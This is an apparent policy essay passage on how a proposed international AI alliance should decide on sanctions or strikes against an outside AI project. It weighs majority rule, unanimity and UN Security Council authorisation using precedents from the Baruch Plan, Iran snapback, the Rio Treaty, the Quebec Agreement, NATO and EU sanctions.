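The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and at least 20 per cent of world population. Until then, a government could sign without paying the costs of sanctions or provoking a superpower on behalf of a coalition too weak to matter. Rich countries would find the population test harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together easily pass the GDP test but have under a tenth of the world's people, so they would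 need India or several other large developing countries to join.

Even when members agree on penalties in advance, someone still has to establish that a project has crossed a line, and in AI research the evidence may be a secret intelligence report like the one the seven governments have not seen. In their summary of the agreement, Amadori and colleagues do not specify who would make that finding. If it required a unanimous vote, each member would regain its veto. If each member could decide for itself, the coalition might not act together. A majority vote or a technical panel would suit the rest of the design better, but members that rejected the finding would still have to impose the embargo.

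A superpower could also pressure members one at a time. One of the proposal's authors has conceded that its first version did not deal with this, and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might keep a wavering member in the coalition, but they would do little to deter a government that feared American or Chinese economic pressure more than anything its partners could impose. The same author thinks the coalition would work only if its leaders were deeply convinced of the danger.

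### The Baruch Plan

For much the same reasons, the United States once asked other governments to give up the veto over punishment. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. His plan drew heavily on the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier American study that had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. OSTI's *International Control* explains that Baruch's one major change was to insist on specific penalties that no Security Council member could veto.

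Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for governments to fix in the treaty itself the penalties for five kinds of violation, from illegal possession of a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. He argued that speed was essential: "The bomb does not wait upon debate. To delay may be to die."

Baruch's argument about delay looks weaker given the figures in his speech. He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch. If it seized one of the authority's plants, it might need twelve months, or perhaps much less if it had prepared in secret. Twelve months is enough time for considerable debate. His better argument was that a veto could prevent punishment altogether, however much time the Council had, and that the violator might itself hold a veto.

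The Soviet Union did hold a veto, and five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a rival plan to ban atomic weapons. Gromyko said the veto "should be retained in any circumstances", according to The Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), while the Chinese and Mexican delegates wanted it removed. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately thought Baruch's clause "unrealistic". Moscow did not oppose punishment as such. In July, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the Soviet plan presupposed sanctions by the Security Council, according to the news report *Atomic Energy*. Moscow could use its veto in the Council to block those sanctions.

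By December the positions had moved closer on everything except punishment. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko accepted majority decisions by inspectors and control bodies where appropriate. The Soviet Union would thus have allowed a majority to decide on inspections but kept a veto over sanctions, which at least applied the stricter rule to the more serious act. Scher and colleagues propose almost the reverse, requiring consensus for a challenge inspection but not for a strike.

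An honest government could have wanted a veto, though Baruch said that only would-be violators did. Gromyko called such statements "light-minded". On 30 December the commission adopted its report, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A state that expected to lose most votes by about that margin would see majority rule as rule by the United States, whether or not it planned to cheat.

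The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto still applied, and the Council did not adopt the plan. Governments could abolish the veto only if the state most likely to want it agreed. The dispute over punishment was probably not the only reason the plan failed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up, as Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts. A plan that left the veto alone might also have failed.

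The nine governments have an easier task in one respect, because they would be giving up vetoes over action against an outsider that has no vote on the treaty. But if the treaty also governs its own members, it raises the problem Baruch faced, which was that a member could block enforcement against itself. In Forethought's design, the United States could do this with its 52 per cent of the vote, unless the treaty made it abstain. The Soviet Union had similar power through its veto in 1946, but under this design the other members would also have kill switches.

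Even the commission's report did not rely entirely on collective punishment, since it noted that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence under the UN Charter. Amadori and colleagues attach much the same right to their sanctions.

### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

In 2015 the permanent members of the Security Council accepted for Iran something close to what Moscow had refused in 1946. The deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme suspended UN sanctions, and the Council's Resolution 2231 included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them. If any state in the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended.

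A veto normally prevents sanctions, but under snapback it could only help restore them. Russia and China, the members most likely to protect Iran, agreed to this rule years before anyone used snapback.

France, Germany and Britain triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. When the Council voted on 19 September, four members supported keeping the sanctions suspended, nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China tried and failed to win a six-month extension, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

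The reversed default seems to have decided the outcome. A Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. If the Europeans had needed a new resolution to impose the sanctions, they would have had exactly nine votes, but Russia or China, which had both just voted to protect Iran's sanctions relief, could have vetoed it.

However, Iran, Russia and China maintained that the Europeans had no valid right to use the procedure and that the returned sanctions had no legal force. A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. Nearly every other member of the Council held that a state outside the deal could not use the procedure, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. A government that can't block a penalty will try to show that nobody properly triggered it. Who decides that a line has been crossed is therefore more important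 in Amadori and colleagues' agreement, because their coalition would not vote on the penalty and so could not settle the dispute that way.

The nine could adopt a snapback of their own. Suppose sanctions on the outside project began 30 days after any member filed a complaint, unless five governments voted to stop them. The two alarmed governments would not have to persuade anyone. The seven doubters could still stop mistaken sanctions, but five of them would have to vote to do so, and a builder trying to avoid sanctions would have to win over five governments. The threshold is critical because if it were nine, either alarmed government could keep the sanctions going by itself, and the alliance would be back to letting one member act alone.

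This works for sanctions because governments can lift them if the alarm turns out to be false. The outside project loses some months of chip deliveries, but the damage is usually not permanent. A strike that went ahead after 30 days because too few governments had objected could not be reversed in the same way, and snapback for Iran did not authorise force.

### What outvoted members do

The most serious worry about majority rule is that outvoted members will leave the alliance or refuse to carry out the decision. A veto prevents this by ensuring that the alliance never acts over a member's objection. The best evidence on what happens without a veto comes from the Rio Treaty, a defence pact that the United States and the Latin American republics signed in 1947.

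Parties to the treaty can adopt collective measures by a two-thirds vote. Diplomatic and economic sanctions, up to a complete break in trade and communications, then bind every party, including those that voted against them. The only exception, under Article 20, is that no state has to use armed force without its consent.

In July 1964 the members voted fifteen to four to break diplomatic relations and suspend trade with Cuba, after Venezuela accused it of arming guerrillas. Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay voted against, but within about two months all of them except Mexico had broken relations anyway. Mexico refused and kept its embassy in Havana. None of the four left the treaty over the vote, and the sanctions went ahead without Mexico.

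Majority voting worked less well in September 2019, when sixteen of the treaty's members voted for measures against Venezuelan government officials. Uruguay cast the only vote against and announced the next day that it was leaving the treaty, though its next government cancelled the withdrawal. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that outvoted governments often comply when the measure requires little of them and the United States strongly favours it. An AI alliance led by Washington could probably rely on the same pressure, but one made up of middle powers could not.

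The Cuban sanctions also showed a flaw in the treaty, which required a two-thirds vote to lift a measure as well as to impose it. In 1974 twelve of the 21 members voted to lift the sanctions, but they needed fourteen. The sanctions stayed until the following year, when the members voted to let each state decide for itself. An alliance that acts on uncertain intelligence should make action easier to stop than to start. For example, the nine could require six votes to begin sanctions, and six again every few months to renew them, so that four doubters would be enough to let them lapse.

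A member of an AI project would lose more by leaving than Uruguay did. Under Forethought's proposal, only members may buy frontier chips, and a country that left would lose its vote and its share of the profits. If it then trained a large model without permission, it would also lose its good standing. These losses would keep some outvoted governments inside. They might also discourage governments from joining, particularly those that expected the United States to decide most votes.

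Refusal to help is harder to prevent, because a member with few votes may control something the alliance needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. If the eight smaller founders in Forethought's design split their 15 per cent of the vote equally, the Netherlands would have less than 2 per cent. The United States could easily outvote it on an embargo, but machines and spare parts would still get out unless Dutch officials stopped them. A sensible majority would therefore include the Dutch even if the treaty didn't require it, which would give the Netherlands something close to a veto, though only over measures that need its help.

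Allowing members to stay out of military action, as the Rio Treaty does, makes majority rule easier to accept. The arrangement works if enough members volunteer. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the treaty's members recommended measures that could include armed force. A few, including Argentina and Venezuela, sent warships to join the American blockade, though the United States had a large enough navy to carry it out without them.

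Under the same rule, six of the nine governments could authorise a strike on the outside project, but only willing members would carry it out, and these might be just the two that raised the alarm. To win the vote, those two would still have had to show their evidence to at least four other governments and convince them.

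## The view that every member must agree

Under majority rule, a government could vote against a strike, keep its own forces at home and still suffer retaliation. Supporters of unanimity conclude that no government should have to risk a war it refused to start.

Some governments might stay out of the alliance for the same reason. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs parliament's approval to send armed forces into operations abroad. A chancellor would struggle to defend a treaty that let other governments attack a foreign data centre on behalf of an alliance that includes Germany. If Germany stayed out, the alliance would lose the company that makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines, and with it some of its leverage over the outside project.

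A veto would also help the seven governments that have not seen the raw intelligence. Any of them could refuse to decide until the two alarmed members shared it with them. Under a two-thirds rule, those two could share it with only the four governments most likely to agree, leaving the other three without it.

### A group that cannot compel its members

The remaining argument for unanimity is that nobody can force a sovereign government to carry out a decision it opposed. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), the economists Maggi and Morelli modelled groups that cannot force their members to comply and identified conditions under which such groups would adopt unanimity.

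*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) presents an earlier version of the model, in which a group faces an endless series of yes-or-no proposals, such as whether to go to war. An action works only if every member takes part. It then benefits all members equally, but some lose more by taking part than they gain, and only the member itself knows how much it loses. When the members choose a voting rule, none can predict which side it will take on future proposals, so they all prefer the rule with the highest average payoff. No court or police force can punish a member that defies a vote, so the member loses only the benefits of future cooperation.

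If someone could enforce the votes, the best rule would usually be a majority of some size. Suppose each action leaves each supporter better off by 4 and each opponent worse off by 6. In a group of nine, an action with six supporters produces a net gain of 24 − 18 = 6, while one with five supporters produces a net loss of 24 − 20 = 4. The group should therefore act when at least six members are in favour.

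Without enforcement, an outvoted member can save itself 6 by refusing to take part. Let *U* be each member's average gain per decision under the voting rule, and let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next decision relative to the present one. The outvoted member complies only if

6 ≤ *δU* / (1 − *δ*).

If each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, the six-vote rule gives a *U* of about 0.29. Members then comply only if *δ* is at least 0.95. If they care less about the future than that, raising the threshold to seven or eight votes doesn't help, because an outvoted member still saves 6 by refusing. Requiring all nine votes solves the problem because nobody is outvoted. Unanimity is therefore the best rule these members will obey, although it gives them less than a thirtieth of the average gain they would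 get from the six-vote rule.

An outvoted member has more reason to defy the vote when the stakes are higher. Suppose a proposal to strike raises every gain and loss tenfold, but comes up so rarely that it adds almost nothing to *U*. An outvoted member now saves 60 by refusing, and complies only if *δ* is above 0.995. Maggi and Morelli show that for groups with an intermediate *δ*, the best arrangement is majority rule for minor issues and unanimity for major ones. They point out that the European Union does roughly this.

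*δ* is hard to estimate for an AI alliance. It rises with the stability of the member governments and with the number of decisions they make together, and a joint project would require many. But governments that expect superintelligence within a few years may doubt that the alliance has much of a future to protect. Majority rule is also easier to sustain among members that usually want the same things, because their cooperation is worth more to them, which favours it among close allies such as Britain and Australia.

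The assumption that everyone must take part is a bigger problem. It suits an embargo in which each member controls some part of the chip supply, but not sabotage, which one government can carry out alone. When Maggi and Morelli relax the assumption, the best rule without enforcement no longer gives every member a veto. If enough members vote yes, they go ahead as a "coalition of the willing", and the others stay out.

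In that version of the model, a member that stays out neither gains nor loses. But a strike on a dangerous AI project would make that member safer if it worked, and might also expose it to retaliation. The formal result therefore supports a veto over embargoes better than a veto over strikes, though most supporters of unanimity care more about strikes. To justify a veto over strikes, they have to rely on the risk of retaliation, which the model leaves out.

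### The bomb that needed two signatures

Britain and the United States adopted a veto of this kind when they built the atomic bomb together. By 1943 the American programme had overtaken the British one, and American officials had stopped sharing most of their results. Winston Churchill wanted access again, and on 19 August 1943, in Quebec, he and Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement to pool their work.

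In the *Quebec Agreement*, as published by Atomic Archive, the United States and Britain promise first never to use the bomb against each other, and second not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". Canada had a seat on the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, but no veto over the bomb's use. Britain's veto was unusually generous for a junior partner, since the United States was paying far more of the cost, as the agreement acknowledged. The United States granted it without telling Congress.

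Roosevelt and Churchill first discussed Japan as a target in September 1944. They agreed that the atomic bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They also agreed that the Japanese should be warned that the bombing would continue until Japan surrendered.

British leaders gave little thought to whether they should consent. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, reconstructed the process from British files. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, Britain's representative on the committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need Britain's answer. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side of the project, mainly discussed what form the consent should take. Churchill twice left the papers unanswered for weeks, then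 initialled his approval on 1 July.

Three days later, Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, chaired a meeting of the committee at the Pentagon. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) covers the matter in two short paragraphs, as the third item on the agenda. Wilson said that his government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan, and the committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed. The committee then discussed what the two governments should disclose about the weapon, and Stimson explained what he had advised President Truman to tell Stalin.

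Britain consented without naming a city or limiting the number of bombs. As Hymans points out, its consent covered Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and would have covered any further targets the Americans chose.

Historians disagree about how much choice Britain had. The British official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought London knew its opinion hardly mattered and complied in the hope of extending the partnership after the war. Other historians argue that Churchill wanted the bomb in order to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Hymans rejects both explanations. He thinks Churchill cared intensely about merging British and American power, but regarded the bomb as little more than a bigger explosive until he read the full report of the first test on 22 July, after he had given Britain's consent.

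Anderson, the scientific adviser Lord Cherwell and the ambassador in Washington, Lord Halifax, were better informed than Churchill, and all three worried about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation. Halifax went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill had refused to tell the full cabinet or the Chiefs of Staff about the project, writing "What can they do about it?" on one of Anderson's requests. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

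Even Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain stopping a determined American government with a flat refusal. He argues only that British officials might have influenced American thinking if Churchill had let them start trying in 1944. Since Britain never refused, nobody knows whether the United States would have honored the clause.

The episode does show how casually a government with a veto can give its consent. The agreement required Britain's consent, and one man gave it by initialling a note. If the nine governments each have a veto, seven leaders could approve an attack just as casually, perhaps to please the most powerful member. Their treaty could make that harder by requiring each cabinet to approve a named target after seeing the evidence, and by having the approval expire after a few weeks.

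### How Britain lost its veto

The clause did not last long after the war. In November 1945 Anderson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, drafted terms that would have replaced consent with prior consultation. Committee minutes published by the U.S. State Department describe their draft as a preliminary working paper, and the governments never turned it into a treaty. Congress, which still did not know what Roosevelt had promised, then passed a law that ended most technical cooperation.

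Congress learned in 1947 that a clause in the atomic agreements let Britain forbid the United States to use its own bomb, and Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were furious. In *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense*, Forrestal recorded a meeting with them that linked the agreements to Marshall Plan aid for Europe. He wrote that Robert Lovett of the State Department explained the clause partly by British fears about what would happen to Britain if the Americans used the bomb in a European war. Those fears were reasonable, since Soviet bombers could reach London much more easily than New York.

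When the committee met on 10 December 1947, Lovett told the British and Canadians that Washington had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debates on European recovery aid, which Britain badly needed. A British member asked what would become of the wartime agreements. Lovett thought the governments should "get these out of the way", apart from anything still useful, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was spying for Moscow, signed those minutes as one of the secretaries. A veto means telling every member about a planned attack, and in this case the Soviet Union had a spy on the committee's staff even though only three governments belonged to it.

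The veto ended on 7 January 1948 with a "modus vivendi", an informal arrangement that the three governments recorded as a committee minute. Two weeks later, Lovett (1948) told Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* that all "embarrassing political provisions", including the one on the bomb, had gone. The British delegates had arrived with instructions not to ship any of their uranium stockpile. But they agreed to run down most of it, and the United States would also receive the entire output of the Belgian Congo for two years. In return, Britain got a limited exchange of technical information, which Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor".

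Attlee tried to recover part of the veto in December 1950, after Truman had alarmed the allies by talking publicly about the bomb in connection with the Korean War. The American diplomat Jessup (1950) noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large* that Truman promised not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, saying that writing would not improve a man's word.

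The next day Truman's advisers drafted a weaker public statement, in which he said only that he hoped never to need the bomb and wished to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. According to a later note with Jessup's memorandum, the British cut the promise from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

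Britain had its veto for about four and a half years and lost it when it needed American money more than the Americans needed British help. The smaller members of an AI alliance could lose theirs the same way if they came to depend on the leading member for computing power. A member that controls something the others can't replace, as the Netherlands does through ASML, would have a better chance of keeping its veto.

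### How NATO reaches a decision

NATO has kept its consensus rule since 1949, while growing from 12 members to 32. Its main political body, the North Atlantic Council, decides without voting. Ambassadors, ministers or heads of government talk until nobody objects. A government can therefore let an operation go ahead without being enthusiastic about it or contributing to it.

Much of the business goes through a "silence procedure". The secretary general circulates a draft decision with a deadline, and the draft takes effect unless a member objects in writing before then. Each member keeps the veto it would have at a meeting, but a doubtful government has to object in writing to use it, and its allies will know who objected.

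Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) argue in *Get Rid of Unanimity* that groups should formalise the difference between disliking a proposal and blocking it by combining majority rule with a separate veto. A member that doubted the evidence could then vote no without stopping the action, and save its veto for decisions it could not accept. The seven doubtful governments might find this easier than choosing between endorsing an attack and blocking it.

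NATO's council of ambassadors can't run a war from day to day, so it delegates. It approves a plan that sets out an operation's aims and stages, along with rules on the use of force. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American officer, then directs the forces members provide. Each government can still restrict what its own forces do.

The war over Kosovo in 1999 tested these arrangements. In October 1998 the Council had approved orders for air strikes on Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians from their homes in the province. In January 1999 it authorized Secretary General Javier Solana to start the strikes, and he did so on 23 March, after peace talks had failed. The Greek public overwhelmingly opposed the bombing. The Greek government took no part in it but did not block it.

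The nineteen allies had agreed on a three-stage campaign. The first stage would hit air defences, the second mainly military targets in and around Kosovo, and the third targets throughout Yugoslavia, including Belgrade. The Council never formally approved the third stage because several governments thought it went too far. Commanders instead attacked many of the same targets under a broad reading of the second stage, after Solana had informally consulted the allies.

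Governments also objected to particular targets. American, British and French leaders reviewed the most sensitive ones. France resisted attacks on bridges in Belgrade, and President Chirac later said that France had saved those still standing. The Dutch reportedly objected to bombing one of Slobodan Milošević's residences because it contained a Rembrandt. All nineteen allies had the same veto in principle, but a government's influence over targets depended largely on what it contributed to the campaign.

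The United States planned its stealth bomber missions and many cruise missile strikes through a separate American system that excluded its allies. The French defence ministry later complained in a review that Washington had conducted part of the war outside NATO's procedures. On 7 May an American stealth bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. The other eighteen NATO governments had agreed to the campaign but had not chosen that target, and China blamed NATO as well as the United States.

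The allies saved some bridges by objecting, but they could not control attacks they knew nothing about. Members of an AI alliance would have the same difficulty if they approved a general plan for sabotage and left the most capable member to decide the details.

### Lending a cyberattack

Sabotage of an AI project would probably involve hacking, and NATO has a separate arrangement for that. At their 2018 summit in Brussels, NATO leaders agreed on how to use "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies". NATO itself has no offensive cyber weapons. A commander can ask for a result, such as the loss of an enemy's communications, and a member with the means may offer to produce it. That member's personnel carry out the attack under national command and law, and they don't have to show the other allies how it works. The United States, Britain, Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands were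 among the first to offer.

Under this arrangement, all members must agree to the operation that the cyberattack supports, and the member providing the attack must also agree to that particular use. The other members learn the intended result but not the method, which limits what a leak can reveal.

The nine governments could copy this by approving an operation to delay the outside project by several months without endangering anyone, and letting one member decide how to do it. But the other eight would be answerable for an attack they could not examine, and would have to trust that member's assurance that the damage would not spread to hospitals or to their own networks.

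The NATO arrangement also covers only NATO operations, so a member can use the same capability alone without consulting the Council. Officials in Washington reportedly argued about whether they had to tell the host governments before a 2016 American operation involving servers in allied countries, which targeted Islamic State's propaganda.

### When one government says no

The European Union gives its members repeated chances to veto sanctions. EU sanctions begin with a foreign policy decision that all 27 governments must accept, though a member may abstain without blocking it. The main economic sanctions on Russia also expire every six months unless all members renew them, so one government could end them by refusing. Under the snapback procedure for Iran, by contrast, a veto could not prevent sanctions from returning.

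Up to the end of 2025 no government had gone that far, but several used the threat to win concessions. In 2022 Hungary held up an oil embargo until the other members exempted pipeline oil, which Hungary depended on. It also got them to remove Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, from the proposed sanctions list. In 2025 Slovakia delayed another set of sanctions for weeks because of a separate plan to phase out Russian gas.

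By then the EU had frozen about 210 billion euros of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it at Euroclear, a financial depository in Belgium. A single veto at the next renewal could have released the money. On 12 December 2025 the other governments removed that risk by passing a regulation under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. The regulation banned the return of the assets and did not have to be renewed every six months. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called it unlawful.

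The majority argued that releasing the money would seriously harm Europe's economy. This was plausible, but the freeze had begun as a foreign policy sanction, and the treaty requires unanimity for those. By changing the legal description of the measure, the governments had also changed the voting rule.

A week later EU leaders got past the objectors in a different way when they agreed to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic let the loan go ahead on condition that they would not have to pay for it. Such an exemption works for money because lenders can divide a debt in advance. But the nine governments could not promise a reluctant member that the outside state would not fire missiles at it.

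Members of an AI alliance could easily avoid a unanimity rule by relabelling an attack. Suppose the treaty required unanimity for "attacks" but let a majority adopt "technical security measures". Governments alarmed by an outside project could then classify disabling its data centre as a technical security measure. A list of prohibited acts would be harder to evade than a general category, but governments in a hurry might still find a way around it.

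### Whether a veto restrains the strongest member

Hungary could not freeze or release 210 billion euros alone, so it had to work through the EU's rules. The United States has usually been able to act outside NATO.

The Kosovo war made many American officers dislike waging war by committee. When NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States accepted some help but began the war in Afghanistan under its own command.

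In February 2003, with an invasion of Iraq approaching, France, Germany and Belgium blocked NATO planning for the defence of Turkey. The allies moved the question to the Defence Planning Committee, which France had left in 1966. Germany and Belgium then gave way, and the planning went ahead. France and Germany kept NATO out of the invasion, but the United States invaded in March with Britain and a few other partners.

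These cases suggest that a unanimity rule mostly controls what a group does together. It can stop the strongest member from using the group's name, and sometimes allied bases, but that member can still use its own aircraft and hackers. The rule still has some value. The United States put up with objections over Kosovo for 78 days because it wanted all nineteen allies behind the campaign. A member that needed its partners' chip factories or intelligence to stop an outside project would have a similar reason to listen to them.

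The Quebec clause went further, because each government promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent, even if it acted alone. NATO's members have made no such general promise about their own forces. If the nine governments want a veto to protect them from the strongest member, they need a similar promise covering sabotage and strikes that any member carries out with its own weapons and in its own name.

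The strongest member may refuse to sign such a clause. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) recommends limiting other countries' influence to a small number of decisions, partly to make the project more feasible. A veto limited to attacks would fit that approach, since attacks should be rare. Washington might still object to it, as the senators objected to the Quebec clause in 1947.

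If the United States did sign, its partners would have few ways to make it comply. They could expel it or stop supplying it, but either would hurt the joint project, and perhaps hurt them more than the United States. The clause would probably work better at stopping the smaller members from acting alone, because they would lose more by leaving. A rule that gives all nine governments the same veto could therefore restrain every member except the United States.

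## The view that an outside body must authorise action

Even if each of the nine governments has a veto, the country whose data centre they plan to attack has no say. Supporters of outside authorisation object that the nine would be judging their own case. They want the governments proposing an attack to convince a body that doesn't share their interests.

Those interests include money, because the nine share the returns from their joint project, and an outside project close to a recursion would be its most serious competitor. If they shut the outside project down, they keep their customers and their technical lead even if it was harmless. This can affect the decision even when ministers are honest, because people accept doubtful evidence more easily when they benefit from accepting it.

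Suppose that stopping a dangerous project prevents a loss of 100, while stopping a harmless one destroys something worth 25. Someone who counted everybody's losses would act only if the chance that the project was dangerous were above 20 per cent. But the alliance's nine members might bear only 5 of the 25, and gain 4 from losing a competitor. If they counted only their own interests, they would act if the chance were above about 1 per cent. A stricter voting rule would make attacks rarer but would not remove the bias, because all nine share the gain.

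In *When is it right to fight?*, Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, raises the same concern about any country that remains "sole judge" of whether a threat is real. He quotes a warning that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan gave in September 2003, six months after the invasion of Iraq. Annan objected to states acting without the Security Council's agreement, whether alone or "in ad hoc coalitions", which fairly describes the nine.

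Most people who hold this view want the Council to decide. Brookings' *Beyond Preemption* (2007) reports that most non-American participants in its discussions, including Europeans, South Asians and Chinese, considered the Council the main, if not the only, body that could authorise force except in self-defence.

### What the Council can do under Chapter VII

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Chapter VII of the UN Charter sets out what the Council can do about a threat to peace.

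Article 39 requires the Council to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat, which gives the Council wide discretion.

Before choosing any penalty, the Council may call for provisional measures under Article 40, without prejudice to anyone's rights. For an AI project, these might be a pause in training and a visit by inspectors. A pause would delay a harmless project by a few weeks. If the builder refused, the Council could take the refusal into account.

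Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade and communications. Under Article 25, all UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. A Council embargo on chips would therefore bind countries along the supply route that had never joined the alliance, which a vote among the alliance's nine members could not do.

If the Council considers that sanctions have failed or would fail, Article 42 allows it to use air, sea or land forces. The Charter's drafters expected governments to make forces available to the Council under standing agreements, but no government ever concluded one. In practice, the Council authorises willing governments to act.

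Under Article 27, each of these decisions needs nine votes and the agreement of the permanent members. The Council has long treated an abstention by a permanent member as agreement, so only a vote against counts as a veto. Any seven members can also block a resolution by withholding their votes.

### Korea, Kuwait and Iran

When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, the UN Security Council found a breach of the peace the same day and called on the North to withdraw. Two days later it recommended that member states help repel the attack. The Soviet Union could have vetoed both resolutions, but its delegate was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government in Taiwan still held China's seat. He returned in August, and Soviet vetoes then stopped the Council from doing much more.

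The Council followed Chapter VII more closely over Kuwait. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded, it cited Articles 39 and 40 and demanded that Iraq withdraw. It imposed an embargo four days later. On 29 November, it authorised governments cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

That authorisation had no end date. In 2003 the Bush administration argued that earlier resolutions still permitted an attack on Iraq, as a Brookings commentary on preventive war notes. The embargo also lasted almost thirteen years, partly because the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to lift it. If the Council ever authorised action against an AI project, it would be wise to name the target and set an expiry date.

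The Security Council acted on Korea and Kuwait in response to invasions. Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison, because it had not yet harmed anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. In July the Council invoked Article 40 and demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. In December it unanimously imposed sanctions, which it tightened three times by 2010. The resolutions cited Article 41 so that no government could treat them as permission to use force. They also did not explicitly declare the programme a threat to the peace. Russia and China could accept sanctions on those terms. The Council later suspended the sanctions under the 2015 deal, which included the snapback procedure.

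When the Council acted against Iran, Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors had already reported its breaches. No treaty forbids a government from training a powerful model, and no inspectorate could tell the Council whether a government was close to a recursion. The Council would have to rely on intelligence from the two alarmed governments or their rivals.

Inspectors also gave the Council good reason to doubt the case for invading Iraq in 2003, because they had found no active weapons programme. The Council did not authorise an invasion, but the United States and its partners invaded anyway and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The Council had its own evidence and was right to hesitate, but it could not stop the attack.

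### Whether an AI project could be a threat to the peace

The Security Council has already treated a whole class of technology, rather than one country or incident, as a threat. Resolution 1540, passed unanimously in April 2004, declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatened international peace. It required every state to adopt laws to keep those weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

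A similar resolution on AI could require every government to stop companies on its territory from starting a recursion. Only a host government that refused to comply would face sanctions. But Resolution 1540 did not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals. An AI version would probably have the same gap, so it might cover a company in a small country but not a Chinese or American government programme.

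The UN Security Council can find a threat to the peace where there is no weapon or hostile plan, as it did in 2014 with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. That precedent helps support treating an AI project as a threat when its owner means no harm but might lose control of the result.

Politically, such a finding is much further off. The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, when Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject. At another debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI. Neither debate produced a resolution. The United States could still ask the Council to act against a rival's project, but other members would cite Kratsios's remarks in response.

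### When the target has a veto

The projects most likely to cause alarm are in the United States or China, or in countries that one of them protects. Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and force. China could therefore veto sanctions on a laboratory in Beijing, and the United States could vote to authorise a strike on a competitor of American companies.

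The veto weakens the claim that the Security Council is an impartial judge. Two of the Council's permanent members, the United States and Britain, are among the nine founders of the alliance Forethought proposes. China or Russia could veto approval for an attack by the alliance, but the United States or Britain could veto any resolution condemning an attack the alliance made without approval.

A veto is less likely if the project is in a country that no permanent member wants to protect. Chinese participants in the discussions behind *Beyond Preemption* indicated that China would probably have supported strikes on Iraq in 2003 on the scale of the four-day bombing of 1998. But a member's willingness to protect a country can change. Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006, but in March 2024, when Russia was receiving North Korean shells for the war in Ukraine,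 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

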